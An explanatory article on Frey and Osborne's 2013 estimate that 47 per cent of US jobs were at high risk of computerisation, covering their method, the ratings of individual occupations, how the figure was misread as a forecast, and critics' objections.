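# Carl Benedikt Frey on Automation and the Future of Work: His Argument and Its Critics

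## Who is Carl Benedikt Frey, and what question does he try to answer?

Carl Benedikt Frey is a Swedish economist and economic historian at the University of Oxford who studies how new technology changes work. According to his official Oxford Martin School profile, *Professor Carl-Benedikt Frey*, he studied economics, history and management at Lund University and completed his doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in 2011. He then founded Oxford's research programme on the future of work, which he still directs at the Oxford Martin School, and he is also Associate Professor of AI and Work at the Oxford Internet Institute. He makes most of his argument in four works. In 2013 he and Michael A. Osborne, an Oxford machine-learning researcher whom the School now lists as Maike Osborne, estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation. *The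 Technology Trap* (2019) is a history of who gained and who lost from earlier machines. A decade after the 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne published a reappraisal of it in light of generative AI. In *How Progress Ends* (2025), Frey asked why periods of rapid innovation end.

In all these works, Frey asks who loses when machines take over work that people used to do, how long the losses last, and whether new work replaces the old. David Ricardo raised these questions in a chapter on machinery in the early nineteenth century, and economists have returned to them in most periods of fast technical change since.

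### Technological unemployment and the two effects of a machine

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) starts from an idea of John Maynard Keynes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes defined "technological unemployment" as the unemployment that results when people discover "means of economising the use of labour" faster than they "can find new uses for labour". By this definition, a machine that saves labour need not leave anyone idle for long, provided that employers find other uses for the labour quickly enough.

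Keynes was writing at the start of the Great Depression, when millions were out of work because of the slump rather than technology. His biographer, Skidelsky (2012), points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost* that Keynes distinguished between the two kinds of unemployment. In a slump, people lose their jobs because the economy has temporarily broken down, and Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936 gave governments the intellectual tools to deal with that. Technological unemployment can arise without a slump.

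Keynes called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" in the next paragraph of the essay, and he expected living standards in progressive countries to be between four and eight times higher within a hundred years. He worried more about how people would fill their time once a fifteen-hour week was enough. Frey and Osborne described the passage as a prediction of widespread technological unemployment, which is a more pessimistic reading than the essay supports. But a phase that is temporary for an economy can outlast the working lives of the people caught in it. Keynes left that problem open, and Frey has spent much of his career on it.

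To explain why such a phase should end, Frey and Osborne drew on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who distinguished two opposing effects of technical progress on employment. In the *destruction effect*, machines replace some workers, who then have to look for other work. In the *capitalisation effect*, companies enter industries where productivity is high and hire workers. More efficient producers can also charge less, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things, and workers are needed to make those.

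Frey and Osborne's historical survey includes an example of how much labour mechanisation could save. In the nineteenth century, two men in an artisan's shop put 118 hours of labour into a single plough. A mechanised factory with 52 workers, many of them using steam power, needed 3.75 hours, which cut the labour per plough by a factor of about 31. Unless farmers bought some thirty times as many ploughs, plough-making as a whole needed fewer hours than before, and jobs to replace the lost work had to come from elsewhere in the economy.

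Frey and Osborne accepted that the capitalisation effect had historically prevailed, and they credited this to workers' ability to learn new skills through education. They were less sure that it would continue to prevail once computers moved into work that depends on thinking, partly because of a study by Paul Beaudry and colleagues. It found that US demand for highly skilled workers had declined over the preceding decade while the supply of graduates kept growing. Graduates were taking less skilled jobs and pushing less educated workers into even less skilled ones, or out of the labour force altogether.

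In the 2013 paper, however, Frey and Osborne estimated only the destruction effect. They said so, and described their result as indicating how much job growth would be needed to make up for the jobs at risk. They did not try to forecast whether that growth would come.

### The task model

Estimating how much work machines might destroy requires an account of what machines can do. The standard account in 2013 came from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They proposed treating work as a series of tasks, which are single activities such as moving an object or performing a calculation, and asked whether a computer could perform each one. An occupation is a class of jobs that combine similar tasks.

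Autor and colleagues' answer depended on a technical sense of the word "routine". A task is routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as a program. This has little to do with how difficult the task is for people. Long division is routine and tidying a room is not, though most people find tidying easier. Autor and colleagues took the underlying idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A skilled driver, for example, cannot state everything that goes into driving, so a programmer who relies on the driver's account cannot encode the skill.

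They also divided tasks into manual and cognitive ones, which gives a grid of four cells. For each cell, they predicted how cheaper computers would affect the people working in it.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, the work of a bank teller. Computers replace workers on a large scale. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing others. Computers make workers more productive. |
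| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers on a large scale. | Cleaning buildings, driving a truck. Computers have little effect either way. |

Autor and colleagues also put the argument into a production function, an equation that relates the inputs of an economy to its output:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Q is output, R is labour in routine tasks, C is computer capital and N is labour in non-routine tasks, chiefly the cognitive ones. The equation adds R and C, so a unit of computing can replace a unit of routine labour. N multiplies the result, so each non-routine worker produces more when there is more routine input, whether from people or computers. For example, a lawyer can do more work when a computer speeds up the search of past cases.

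The only driver of change in the model is a fall in the price of computing. Employers will not pay more for routine labour than for the computer that could replace it, so the routine wage falls along with that price. Firms also buy more computing, which makes non-routine labour more valuable. If β is one half, for instance, halving the price of computing halves the wage for a unit of routine labour and doubles the wage for a unit of non-routine labour. Workers who can do either kind of task then move to non-routine tasks.

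To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined employment records for 1960 to 1998 with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government catalogue of what each job involves. They set the 1960 average for each type of task at 50. By 1998 the average had risen to 58.7 for non-routine analytic work and 62.2 for non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading. It had fallen to 44.4 for routine cognitive work. Routine manual work rose until about 1980, then fell back to 49.2. The shift away from routine work was concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest. It was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before most workplaces had computers. This pattern is good evidence for the model, since a general rise in schooling would not have produced it.

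The grid also helps to explain *job polarisation*, the growth of high-paid and low-paid occupations while middle-paid ones shrink. Clerks, bookkeepers and assembly workers tended to earn middling wages, and much of their work was routine. Computers made highly paid managers and professionals more productive, but they could not supply the flexibility and physical adaptability required of cleaners and other low-paid service workers. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning summed up the result in the title of a 2007 paper, "Lousy and Lovely Jobs". David Autor and David Dorn found that the share of working hours in service occupations in the United States grew by 30 per cent between 1980 and 2005, after being flat or falling for three decades.

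The grid does not fully explain why low-paid jobs multiplied. Computers leave non-routine manual tasks largely unchanged, and in the 2003 data such tasks declined from 50 to 41.3. Autor and Dorn added that as computers pushed down wages for routine tasks, the people who had done them moved into low-paid services. A rival explanation for the decline of routine jobs is that employers moved much information-based work abroad over the same decades. Frey and Osborne thought that both causes probably contributed.

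### Why the grid looked out of date by 2013

Autor and colleagues had illustrated non-routine work with two tasks most adults find easy, driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque. A year later Levy and Murnane also used driving as an example, writing in a book that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it is hard to imagine finding the rules for it. In October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. By then software could also read a good deal of handwriting.

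Frey and Osborne thought that engineers had found a way to automate driving without discovering the driver's hidden rules. A computer still needs a well-specified problem, including a measure of success that someone can check, but large collections of data can now provide the specification. For handwriting recognition, engineers gather samples in many styles, together with the correct reading of each. The samples cover variety that a programmer could never have listed in advance, and engineers can count how many the algorithm reads correctly and adjust it until the count improves. Translation software improved in a similar way, using United Nations documents that human experts had translated into six languages. For cars, detailed three-dimensional maps of the roads simplified navigation, and engineers could deal with snow by storing a record of how the road looked the last time it snowed.

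If this is right, the line between routine and non-routine tasks reflects the programming methods of a certain period and will move as those methods change. Autor and colleagues partly expected this. They wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and noted that pattern-recognising software such as neural networks was under development but had so far played little part. Frey and Osborne agreed that the grid had predicted the effects of twentieth-century computers well, but they objected to using it as a guide to the next few decades.

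Frey and Osborne predicted that legal writing and truck driving, which Autor and colleagues had classed as non-routine, would soon be automated, while persuading would not. They argued that, given enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task outside a limited set of "engineering bottlenecks". A few modified Priuses are thin evidence for a claim about truck drivers. Frey and Osborne were careful to say that they were judging what was technically possible and could not capture everything that goes into an employer's decision to automate. They kept the production function of Autor and colleagues but replaced routine and non-routine labour with labour that is susceptible to *computerisation*, their word for automating a job with computer-controlled equipment, and labour that is not.

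After that change, Frey and Osborne needed a new way to sort occupations. They used the 2010 version of O\*NET, an online database, developed for the US Department of Labor, of the tasks, skills and abilities that each occupation requires. O\*NET succeeded the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which was last revised in 1991. The economist Alan Blinder had already used O\*NET to estimate, in 2009, that firms could move 22 to 29 per cent of US jobs abroad within a decade or two.

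### Where Frey stands in late 2026

"I don't think we're about to have mass unemployment," Frey said in *Is AI the cure for economic stagnation?* (2025), an article from the accountancy body ICAEW. He thinks generative AI still needs a person to oversee it in most activities, and that its main effect is to let less skilled people do skilled work. He compares it to satellite navigation, which made a taxi driver's memory of London's streets much less valuable and let anyone with a licence compete. On this view, many professionals keep working but lose standing.

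Frey told the World Economic Forum (2026) in an interview at Davos that the number of jobs will depend on what people use AI for. If firms only automate existing work, he expects modest productivity growth and little job growth. If AI leads to new industries, he expects new jobs to follow. He also said the gains can be slow to spread, and that those from the factory system took around seven decades to reach most of the population.

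His recent doubts are more about growth than about jobs. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), an essay for Social Europe, he argued that checking AI's output will take up much of the time it saves, and he warned that firms which hire fewer juniors will later lack the experts to do the checking. In November 2026 he still argued that new technology does not necessarily raise productivity, in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, an interview with Partridge (2026) for *MoneyWeek*.

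## How did Frey and Osborne arrive at 47 per cent?

The 47 per cent figure is the share of American jobs in 2010 in occupations with an estimated probability of computerisation above 0.7. Frey and Osborne first named the abilities they thought machines lacked. They then judged by hand whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations, and fitted a statistical model to those judgements. They used the model to estimate the probability for 702 occupations and added up the jobs in those above 0.7.

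### The production function

The paper's production function has the same form as the one that Autor and colleagues used, but it divides labour differently:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β, with β between 0 and 1

L_S is labour in tasks susceptible to computerisation, and L_NS is labour in tasks that are not. They take the places of routine and non-routine labour, so computer capital, C, can replace L_S and makes L_NS more productive. The exponent β sets how much output, Q, depends on L_NS, from not at all at β = 0 to entirely at β = 1.

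Suppose that β is one half and that an economy has 60 units of susceptible labour, 40 of computing and 100 of non-susceptible labour. Output is the square root of 100 × 100, which is 100. Computing then becomes cheaper, and firms buy 40 more units of it to replace 40 units of labour. Susceptible labour and computing still add up to 100, so output is unchanged, but 40 units of labour are idle. If those workers all move into non-susceptible tasks, output rises to the square root of 100 × 140, or about 118. Frey and Osborne assumed that workers would move this way, towards whichever tasks paid them better, but their estimate covers only the work that people would leave.

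Frey and Osborne did not estimate β, and the 47 per cent does not depend on it. The equation matters because it splits all work into two kinds, which leaves the question of what belongs in L_NS. They defined it as the sum of three kinds of labour:

L_NS = L_PM + L_C + L_SI

Frey and Osborne identified engineering bottlenecks in tasks that need perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence. They treated all other work as susceptible to automation, provided that engineers could gather enough data about it. This reverses the older model's default assumption, so their estimate depends heavily on whether the list of bottlenecks is complete.

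### The three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne drew the bottlenecks from research on machine learning and robotics, and from a workshop at Oxford's engineering department.

*Perception and manipulation* covers seeing and handling things in untidy surroundings. Robots in 2013 could recognise simple shapes but had trouble identifying objects in a cluttered scene. Homes are often cluttered, whereas warehouses, supermarkets and hospitals already have room for large things on wheels. Robots also handled irregular objects unreliably when a task varied slightly each time, and engineers had not found a good way for a robot to notice that it had dropped something and recover. Citing an American robotics roadmap, Frey and Osborne judged that engineers were unlikely to solve these problems fully within a decade or two.

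*Creative intelligence* is the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are both new and valuable, a definition Frey and Osborne took from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. They thought value was harder to program than novelty. A drawing program called AARON had produced thousands of line drawings, and David Cope's EMI software composed music in the style of particular composers. But it was difficult to specify in a program what makes a drawing or a joke good, because people disagree about it and their tastes change.

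*Social intelligence* is needed for negotiating, persuading and caring for people. Software had trouble recognising natural human emotion in real time, and more trouble responding sensibly to it. It could not even hold a convincing conversation by text. In the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that began in 1990, judges exchange messages with a program and a person and try to tell which is which, and the programs had so far failed to pass as human. Frey and Osborne attributed this to the amount of common-sense knowledge that people have but find hard to put into words, which is Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge applied to conversation instead of driving.

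Firms can sometimes get round a bottleneck by changing the work. Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could work out their exact position without interpreting their surroundings. Builders can assemble parts of a house in a factory, where the weather and the site's layout don't matter. Frey and Osborne tried to allow for such simplification when they judged occupations.

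Frey and Osborne also needed to measure how much of each ability a job requires. O\*NET was not designed to measure whether machines could do a job, so they chose nine of its variables to represent the bottlenecks. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted 246 job characteristics that Frey and Osborne could have chosen from.

| Bottleneck | O\*NET variable | What it measures |
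|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | Precise finger movements with very small objects |
| | Manual dexterity | Quick movements of the hands and arms to grasp, move or assemble objects |
| | Cramped work space, awkward positions | How often the job involves working in such conditions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | Coming up with unusual or clever ideas, or creative solutions to a problem |
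| | Fine arts | Knowledge of the theory and techniques of music, dance, visual arts, drama and sculpture |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | Noticing how others react and understanding why |
| | Negotiation | Bringing people together and reconciling their differences |
| | Persuasion | Getting others to change their minds or behaviour |
| | Assisting and caring for others | Giving personal help, medical attention or emotional support |

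The variable for cramped spaces measures how often an occupation involves working in them. For the other eight variables, Frey and Osborne used O\*NET's rating of the level an occupation requires, which O\*NET illustrates with examples. Screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges into crates as quickly as possible takes a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery takes a high level. For originality, Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, quote the examples of opening a locked door with a credit card (level 2) and inventing a new man-made fibre (level 6).

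### Seventy occupations labelled by hand

These scores measure how much originality or dexterity an occupation needs, but not how much is enough to keep a machine from doing the work. Frey and Osborne wrote that they would ideally have compared two identical economies, only one of which had the new technology. Their second choice was to test a model on past data, as Autor and colleagues had. But most of the technology they had in mind was not yet widely used, so they had no record of it to study.

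Frey and Osborne drew their method from research on which jobs firms could move abroad. Alan Blinder had read the O\*NET description of each occupation and assigned it a score by judgement. Such scores are hard to replicate, and researchers may unconsciously bias them towards what they already believe. The economists Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer had instead calculated a ranking from O\*NET's standard variables. This avoids those problems, but the variables were collected for other purposes. Blinder found that some earlier rankings of this type put lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move abroad and made data entry look almost impossible to move. Frey and Osborne combined the two approaches by judging some occupations themselves and using the O\*NET variables to extend those judgements to the rest.

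Frey and Osborne made the judgements with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on the Oxford workshop. For each of 70 occupations, the group looked over the O\*NET job description and task list and asked whether the tasks could "be sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. An occupation received a 1 only if they considered all its tasks automatable, and otherwise a 0. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about.

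Under this question, an occupation should get a 0 if it includes a single task that machines cannot do. But the question is lenient about data, because the group could assume that the necessary data existed even where nobody had yet collected any.

According to Coelli and Borland, 37 of the 70 occupations received a 1 and 33 a 0. They also sorted the occupations into the four cells of Autor and colleagues' grid. Of the 20 routine occupations, all but plumbers received a 1, including cashiers, file clerks and sewing machine operators. Of the 50 non-routine occupations, 18 received a 1, including accountants, loan officers, insurance underwriters, technical writers and dishwashers. Coelli and Borland classed drivers as routine, although Autor and colleagues had used driving as an example of non-routine work, so 18 is if anything an undercount. Frey and Osborne had therefore already departed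 from the older model when they labelled the occupations by hand, before they applied any algorithm.

The occupations with a 0 included chief executives, surgeons, lawyers, physicists, economists, clergy, hairdressers, waiters, and hunters and trappers.

### From 70 labels to 702 ratings

The 2010 version of O\*NET described 903 occupations. Frey and Osborne merged the more finely divided ones to match the categories in official employment statistics and dropped those without data, which left 702. Each occupation now had nine scores, so it can be treated as a point in nine-dimensional space, where occupations with similar scores lie close together. Seventy of the points had labels, and Frey and Osborne had to produce estimates for the other 632.

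The method is easier to picture with two dimensions. Imagine a map with originality running from west to east and persuasion from south to north, and a pin for each labelled occupation. Frey and Osborne used a *Gaussian process classifier*, which in effect lays a flexible sheet over the map that is high around the pins marked 1 and low around those marked 0. The height of the sheet at any point is called f. The higher f is, the more automatable the model rates an occupation at that point.

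A formula for the similarity of two occupations determines how much each labelled occupation affects the estimates for others. In the version Frey and Osborne chose, similarity is proportional to exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two occupations and ℓ is a length that controls how quickly similarity fades. The expression equals 0.61 when two occupations are ℓ apart. When they are 3ℓ apart, it equals 0.01, and the label of one has almost no effect on the estimate for the other. Brandes and Wattenhofer therefore describe the ratings as a function of each job's distance to the labelled jobs.

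The logistic function then converts f, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 2 gives 0.88 and an f of −2 gives 0.12. An occupation unlike any of the 70 would have an f near zero and a probability near one half, because the labels contain no information about it. (Many different sheets would fit the same pins, and the full method averages over them, giving more weight to the likelier ones.)

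Logistic regression, a simpler method, uses the same conversion but calculates f as a weighted sum of the nine scores, so an extra point of originality changes f by the same amount in every occupation. With the flexible sheet, originality can have a large effect on f in some jobs and almost none in others, depending on the other eight scores.

To compare the methods, Frey and Osborne split the 70 labelled occupations at random into two halves. They fitted each model to one half, used it to predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. They measured success by the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 than to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

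The chosen model had an average AUC of 0.894. This means that when it compared an occupation the researchers had labelled automatable with one they had labelled not automatable, it gave the first a higher probability of automation about 89 times in 100. A second Gaussian process model with a slightly different similarity formula reached 0.893, and logistic regression reached 0.827. The chosen model's score is good evidence that the researchers' opinions followed a pattern that the nine variables could capture, but it cannot show that those opinions were correct. Frey and Osborne noted that the true answer for an occupation would be known only once somebody had automated it.

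For the final estimates, Frey and Osborne fitted the model to all 70 labels and calculated a probability for all 702 occupations, including the 70. They treated the labels as imperfect measurements, so an occupation's probability could contradict its label. Surveyors had a label of 1 but a probability of 0.38, and waiters had a label of 0 but a probability of 0.94.

In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) defended the rating for waiters. They argued that the algorithm had corrected the experts, and that the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had proved it right in 2016. Eatsa is relevant to a rating of what is technically possible, but one chain does not show whether machines could do everything waiters do in other restaurants.

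### From ratings to a share of jobs

The 702 occupations accounted for 138.44 million US jobs in 2010. Frey and Osborne left out another 4.63 million, or 3 per cent, in miscellaneous categories for which O\*NET had no data. Together these make up the 143.07 million jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group* (2012).

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability was above 0.7 and low risk if it was below 0.3. They then added up the jobs in each group. High-risk occupations held 47 per cent of employment, which is about 65 million jobs. Medium-risk occupations held 19 per cent, or about 26 million, and low-risk occupations 33 per cent, or about 46 million. (The percentages add up to 99 because of rounding.)

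To illustrate the calculation, suppose an economy has 1,000 workers in four occupations, and the classifier has already produced a value of f for each occupation.

| Occupation | Workers | f | P | Risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket clerks | 400 | 2.5 | 0.92 | High |
| Van drivers | 150 | 1.0 | 0.73 | High |
| Lift repairers | 200 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Medium |
| Midwives | 250 | −3.0 | 0.05 | Low |

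For the van drivers, exp(−1) is 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73. That is above 0.7, so all 150 count as high risk, along with the 400 ticket clerks. High-risk jobs make up 550 out of 1,000, or 55 per cent of employment. Medium-risk jobs make up 20 per cent and low-risk jobs make up 25 per cent.

Once an occupation has passed the cut-off, its exact probability makes no difference to the high-risk share. The clerks would add the same 40 percentage points at 0.71 as at 0.92. The lift repairers add nothing, although their estimated probability of being automatable is slightly above 0.5. If the van drivers' f were 0.8 instead of 1.0, their probability would be 0.69, and the high-risk share would fall from 55 to 40 per cent.

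Several real occupations fell just below the cut-off, so a different cut-off would have changed the 47 per cent figure. Delivery drivers and maids were both at 0.69, city bus drivers at 0.67 and janitors at 0.66. None of their jobs count towards the 47 per cent, even though the researchers had given both groups of drivers a label of 1. Drivers of heavy trucks, at 0.79, are included.

### Which jobs were at risk

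The high-risk group included most workers in transport and logistics, the bulk of office and administrative support staff, and workers in production. It also included a substantial share of jobs in services, sales and construction, which Frey and Osborne found more surprising. They attributed the sales result to jobs such as cashier, rental clerk and telemarketer, which involve dealing with people all day but, in their view, do not require much social intelligence. Installation, maintenance and repair jobs were mostly in the medium group. Management, business and finance, education, healthcare, the arts and media, and engineering and science were mostly low risk.

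Coelli and Borland compared these ratings with Autor and colleagues' grid, using 2013 employment data. High-risk occupations made up 81 per cent of routine cognitive jobs and 61 per cent of routine manual jobs, much as the older model would suggest, but only 12 per cent of non-routine cognitive jobs. The large difference was in non-routine manual work such as cleaning, cooking and personal services. Autor and colleagues had expected computers to have little effect there, but 49 per cent of those jobs were rated high-risk.

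The averages for the nine variables help to explain this. On a 100-point scale, originality averaged 51 in low-risk occupations, 35 in medium-risk ones and 32 in high-risk ones. Persuasion and social perceptiveness followed a similar pattern. Manual dexterity rose with risk, from 22 in the low-risk group to 34 in the medium-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group. An occupation therefore avoided a high risk rating mainly because it required creative and social skills, and manual dexterity did little to lower its rating.

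Frey and Osborne nevertheless thought that all three bottlenecks were visible in the results. They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline with two waves of computerisation. The first would affect the high-risk group. Progress would then slow to a "technological plateau" while engineers worked on perception and manipulation, the main obstacle in the medium group. The second wave would depend on advances in creative and social intelligence. The average scores only weakly support the plateau. The score for cramped work spaces is highest in the medium group, but both dexterity scores are slightly higher in the high-risk group, which is supposed to be automated first.

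Occupations with higher pay and more graduates had lower probabilities of automation. The Oxford Martin School (2016) reported that the White House had used the ratings in that year's *Economic Report of the President* to compare occupations by wage. The median probability was 83 per cent for occupations that paid less than $20 an hour, 31 per cent for those between $20 and $40, and 4 per cent for those above $40. Brandes and Wattenhofer found that jobs requiring more education also had lower probabilities, while training on the job made only a marginal difference. The choice of variables probably produced part of this pattern, since well-paid professionals and managers tend to do work that calls for originality, negotiation and persuasion.

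If the ratings were right, job polarisation would end, because computerisation would now mainly affect low-skill, low-wage work, including the service jobs that displaced workers had been moving into. Frey and Osborne concluded that these workers would have to acquire creative and social skills and then move again, into tasks that require them.

### Ratings for individual occupations

The paper's appendix ranks all 702 occupations, from recreational therapists at 0.0028 to telemarketers at 0.99. The table gives a selection, including the hand labels for those occupations that had them.

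| Occupation | Probability | Hand label |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.004 | 0 |
| Registered nurses | 0.009 | 0 |
| Lawyers | 0.035 | 0 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | – |
| Software developers (applications) | 0.042 | – |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 | – |
| Hairdressers | 0.11 | 0 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | – |
| Home health aides | 0.39 | – |
| Economists | 0.43 | 0 |
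| Computer programmers | 0.48 | – |
| Personal care aides | 0.74 | – |
| Barbers | 0.80 | – |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | 1 |
| Retail salespersons | 0.92 | – |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 | 1 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 0.94 | 1 |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 1 |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | – |

Frey and Osborne thought the gap between lawyers and paralegals made sense. Software could already search legal documents, which was much of a paralegal's work, and lawyers who used the results would become more productive. They attributed the low ratings in science and engineering largely to the creative intelligence involved in tasks such as a mathematician's "developing new principles". Other gaps are harder to explain. Barbers were rated 0.80 and hairdressers 0.11. Personal care aides were rated high risk and home health aides were not, though both look after people who need help with daily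 life.

The ratings for software work do not fit the paper's account of the technology. Frey and Osborne wrote that even software engineers' work might soon be largely computerisable. Algorithms could already find bugs, and with large enough databases of code they might eventually learn to write programs to a human's specification. Yet the model rated application developers at 0.042, about as safe as mathematicians, and programmers, who do many of the same tasks, at 0.48. The researchers had labelled neither occupation, so the model rated both from their nine O\*NET scores alone, without using what Frey and Osborne knew about progress in automatic programming.

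## What did the 47 per cent figure claim, and how was it read?

Frey and Osborne estimated only whether machines could do a job, not whether employers would use them or whether total employment would fall. If their rating of 0.94 for accountants is right, machines could probably do all of an accountant's work. Employers might still keep accountants, because the machines may cost more or clients may refuse to deal with machines. Even if employers did replace the accountants, total employment need not fall, since the accountants might find other work.

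### What the paper left out

"We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," Frey and Osborne wrote in a section on the limits of their method, and they repeated the point in their conclusions. They also listed several factors affecting the outcome that they had not modelled.

Frey and Osborne's estimate takes no account of future wages, capital prices or labour shortages, though a firm has little reason to buy a machine if workers are cheaper. In the eighteenth century, cotton producers at first mechanised only in Britain, where wages were much higher relative to the price of capital than in other countries. Frey and Osborne expected wages to rise relative to capital prices in the long run, so they thought cost would delay computerisation rather than prevent it.

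The delay between machines being able to do a job and employers buying them can be long. According to the AI company Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can now perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, and if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed on Anthropic's index, and Frey and Osborne also rated most transport and logistics work as high risk. For these jobs, their ratings look much better as a judgement of what machines could do than as a forecast of what employers would buy.

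Frey and Osborne also declined to predict what governments and the public would allow. In 2013 California and Nevada were changing their laws to permit driverless cars, and other states would have to do the same. In 2011 the British government scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors resisted it.

The estimate also excludes new jobs, since it covers only the destruction effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected net employment growth across the major occupations up to 2020, and Frey and Osborne offered no competing projection. A country could lose 47 per cent of its existing jobs and still end up with more people in work.

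### "Perhaps a decade or two"

Frey and Osborne made these limits less clear by not keeping to them throughout the paper. They described the high-risk occupations as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which gives a rough timescale despite the word "unspecified". In the conclusions, they described the high-risk jobs as "jobs we expect could be automated relatively soon", again suggesting a decade or two.

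The passage on the two waves of computerisation, five pages before the disclaimer, went further and addressed adoption. On its "rough timeline", occupations with high ratings "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

The method does not produce a timeline. The researchers who labelled the 70 occupations judged "state of the art" equipment, and nobody asked them for a date. A higher probability of automation also does not mean earlier automation, just as a patient who is 90 per cent likely to have an infection did not necessarily catch it sooner than one who is 40 per cent likely to have it. The plateau between the waves may also be a by-product of the classifier.

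Lippolis (2019), in *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries*, argued that the word "susceptible" is ambiguous. It could mean that the technology to automate a job already exists but firms have yet to use it, or that engineers have yet to develop the technology. If the technology exists, the ratings contain no information about future progress. If it doesn't, Frey and Osborne were forecasting technology, which they had said was notoriously difficult. They had cited Marvin Minsky's famously wrong claim in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

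Lippolis also objected that if the figure refers to technology that already exists, a probability makes no sense, because a job is either automatable today or not. This goes too far, since a probability can express uncertainty about the present. Lippolis also partly defended the timeline, arguing that jobs that closely resemble the ones machines can already do may be the next to go. That would put occupations in a rough order, but it would not show whether the process takes ten years or sixty.

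### How the figure spread

The paper was famous well before a journal published it. Frey and Osborne released it as a working paper in September 2013, and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published it in 2017 with only minor changes. *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a University of Oxford case study for a national assessment of research, reports that other works had cited it 7,625 times by August 2020. In 2015 the BBC used the paper's ratings in an online tool called "Will a robot take your job?", which received 1.3 million views on its first day and 2 million within a week. The tool's name implies a forecast of adoption, although the ratings concern feasibility.

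Other outlets made the same change. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* described the paper as predicting that 47 per cent of US jobs "could be lost due to automation", and named *The Washington Post*, *The Economist* and *The Verge* among those that had covered it. In The Conversation in 2019, Coelli and Borland complained that headlines had almost entirely lost the distinction between what was feasible and what would happen. Yet in the same article they wrote that the study predicted many jobs were "at high risk of being lost in ten to 15 years". The phrase "at risk" probably contributes to the confusion, since even two careful critics slipped while explaining the distinction. People normally use it for events that may happen to them, such as redundancy, and not for what an engineer could build.

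Governments and central banks also took up the figure. The University of Oxford, which has an interest in emphasising the paper's influence, gives specific examples in a case study. They include the White House's comparison of ratings and wages, and Britain's Taylor Review of working practices, which cited the paper in 2017 and led to the government's *Good Work Plan* a year later. In a 2015 speech, the Bank of England's chief economist used an exercise based on the same method to say that up to 15 million jobs in Britain and 80 million in the United States were at risk. The American total is well above the roughly 65 million jobs in Frey and Osborne's own high-risk group.

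In most of these cases the recommendation was more education and training, which assumes only that many workers will have to change what they do. That is a modest inference from the ratings. Other people drew conclusions that depend on a lasting shortage of work. Olli Kangas, whom the New Statesman described as one of the chief architects of Finland's 2017–18 basic income trial, cited the study. In Australia, Coelli and Borland reported, it led to calls for a universal basic income and for a "work guarantee" to share out the remaining jobs. LSE's *Are the robots about to take all the jobs?* described seminars on a welfare state for a "post-work world" as "all the rage".

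Frey himself does not support a universal basic income. He told the New Statesman in 2020 that replacing existing welfare systems with one would worsen inequality. He preferred a negative income tax, which sets a floor under incomes and leaves people a reason to earn more.

### American ratings in other countries

The ratings describe American occupations, but researchers soon applied them elsewhere. The simplest way is to keep the ratings and substitute local employment figures. Researchers did this for the European Union in an analysis that Naked Capitalism republished as *Technology Displacing Jobs*. They used the same risks as the 2013 paper and only had to translate the American occupation codes into the international ones.

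With this method, countries differ only in the share of workers in each occupation. Retail salespersons, rated 0.92, add 3 percentage points to a country's high-risk share if they make up 3 per cent of its workers, and 10 points if they make up 10 per cent. The calculation assumes that selling involves the same tasks in every country. It would give the same 0.92 to a market seller who haggles with customers and a chain-store seller who hardly needs to negotiate, even though negotiation is one of the nine abilities that lower an occupation's rating.

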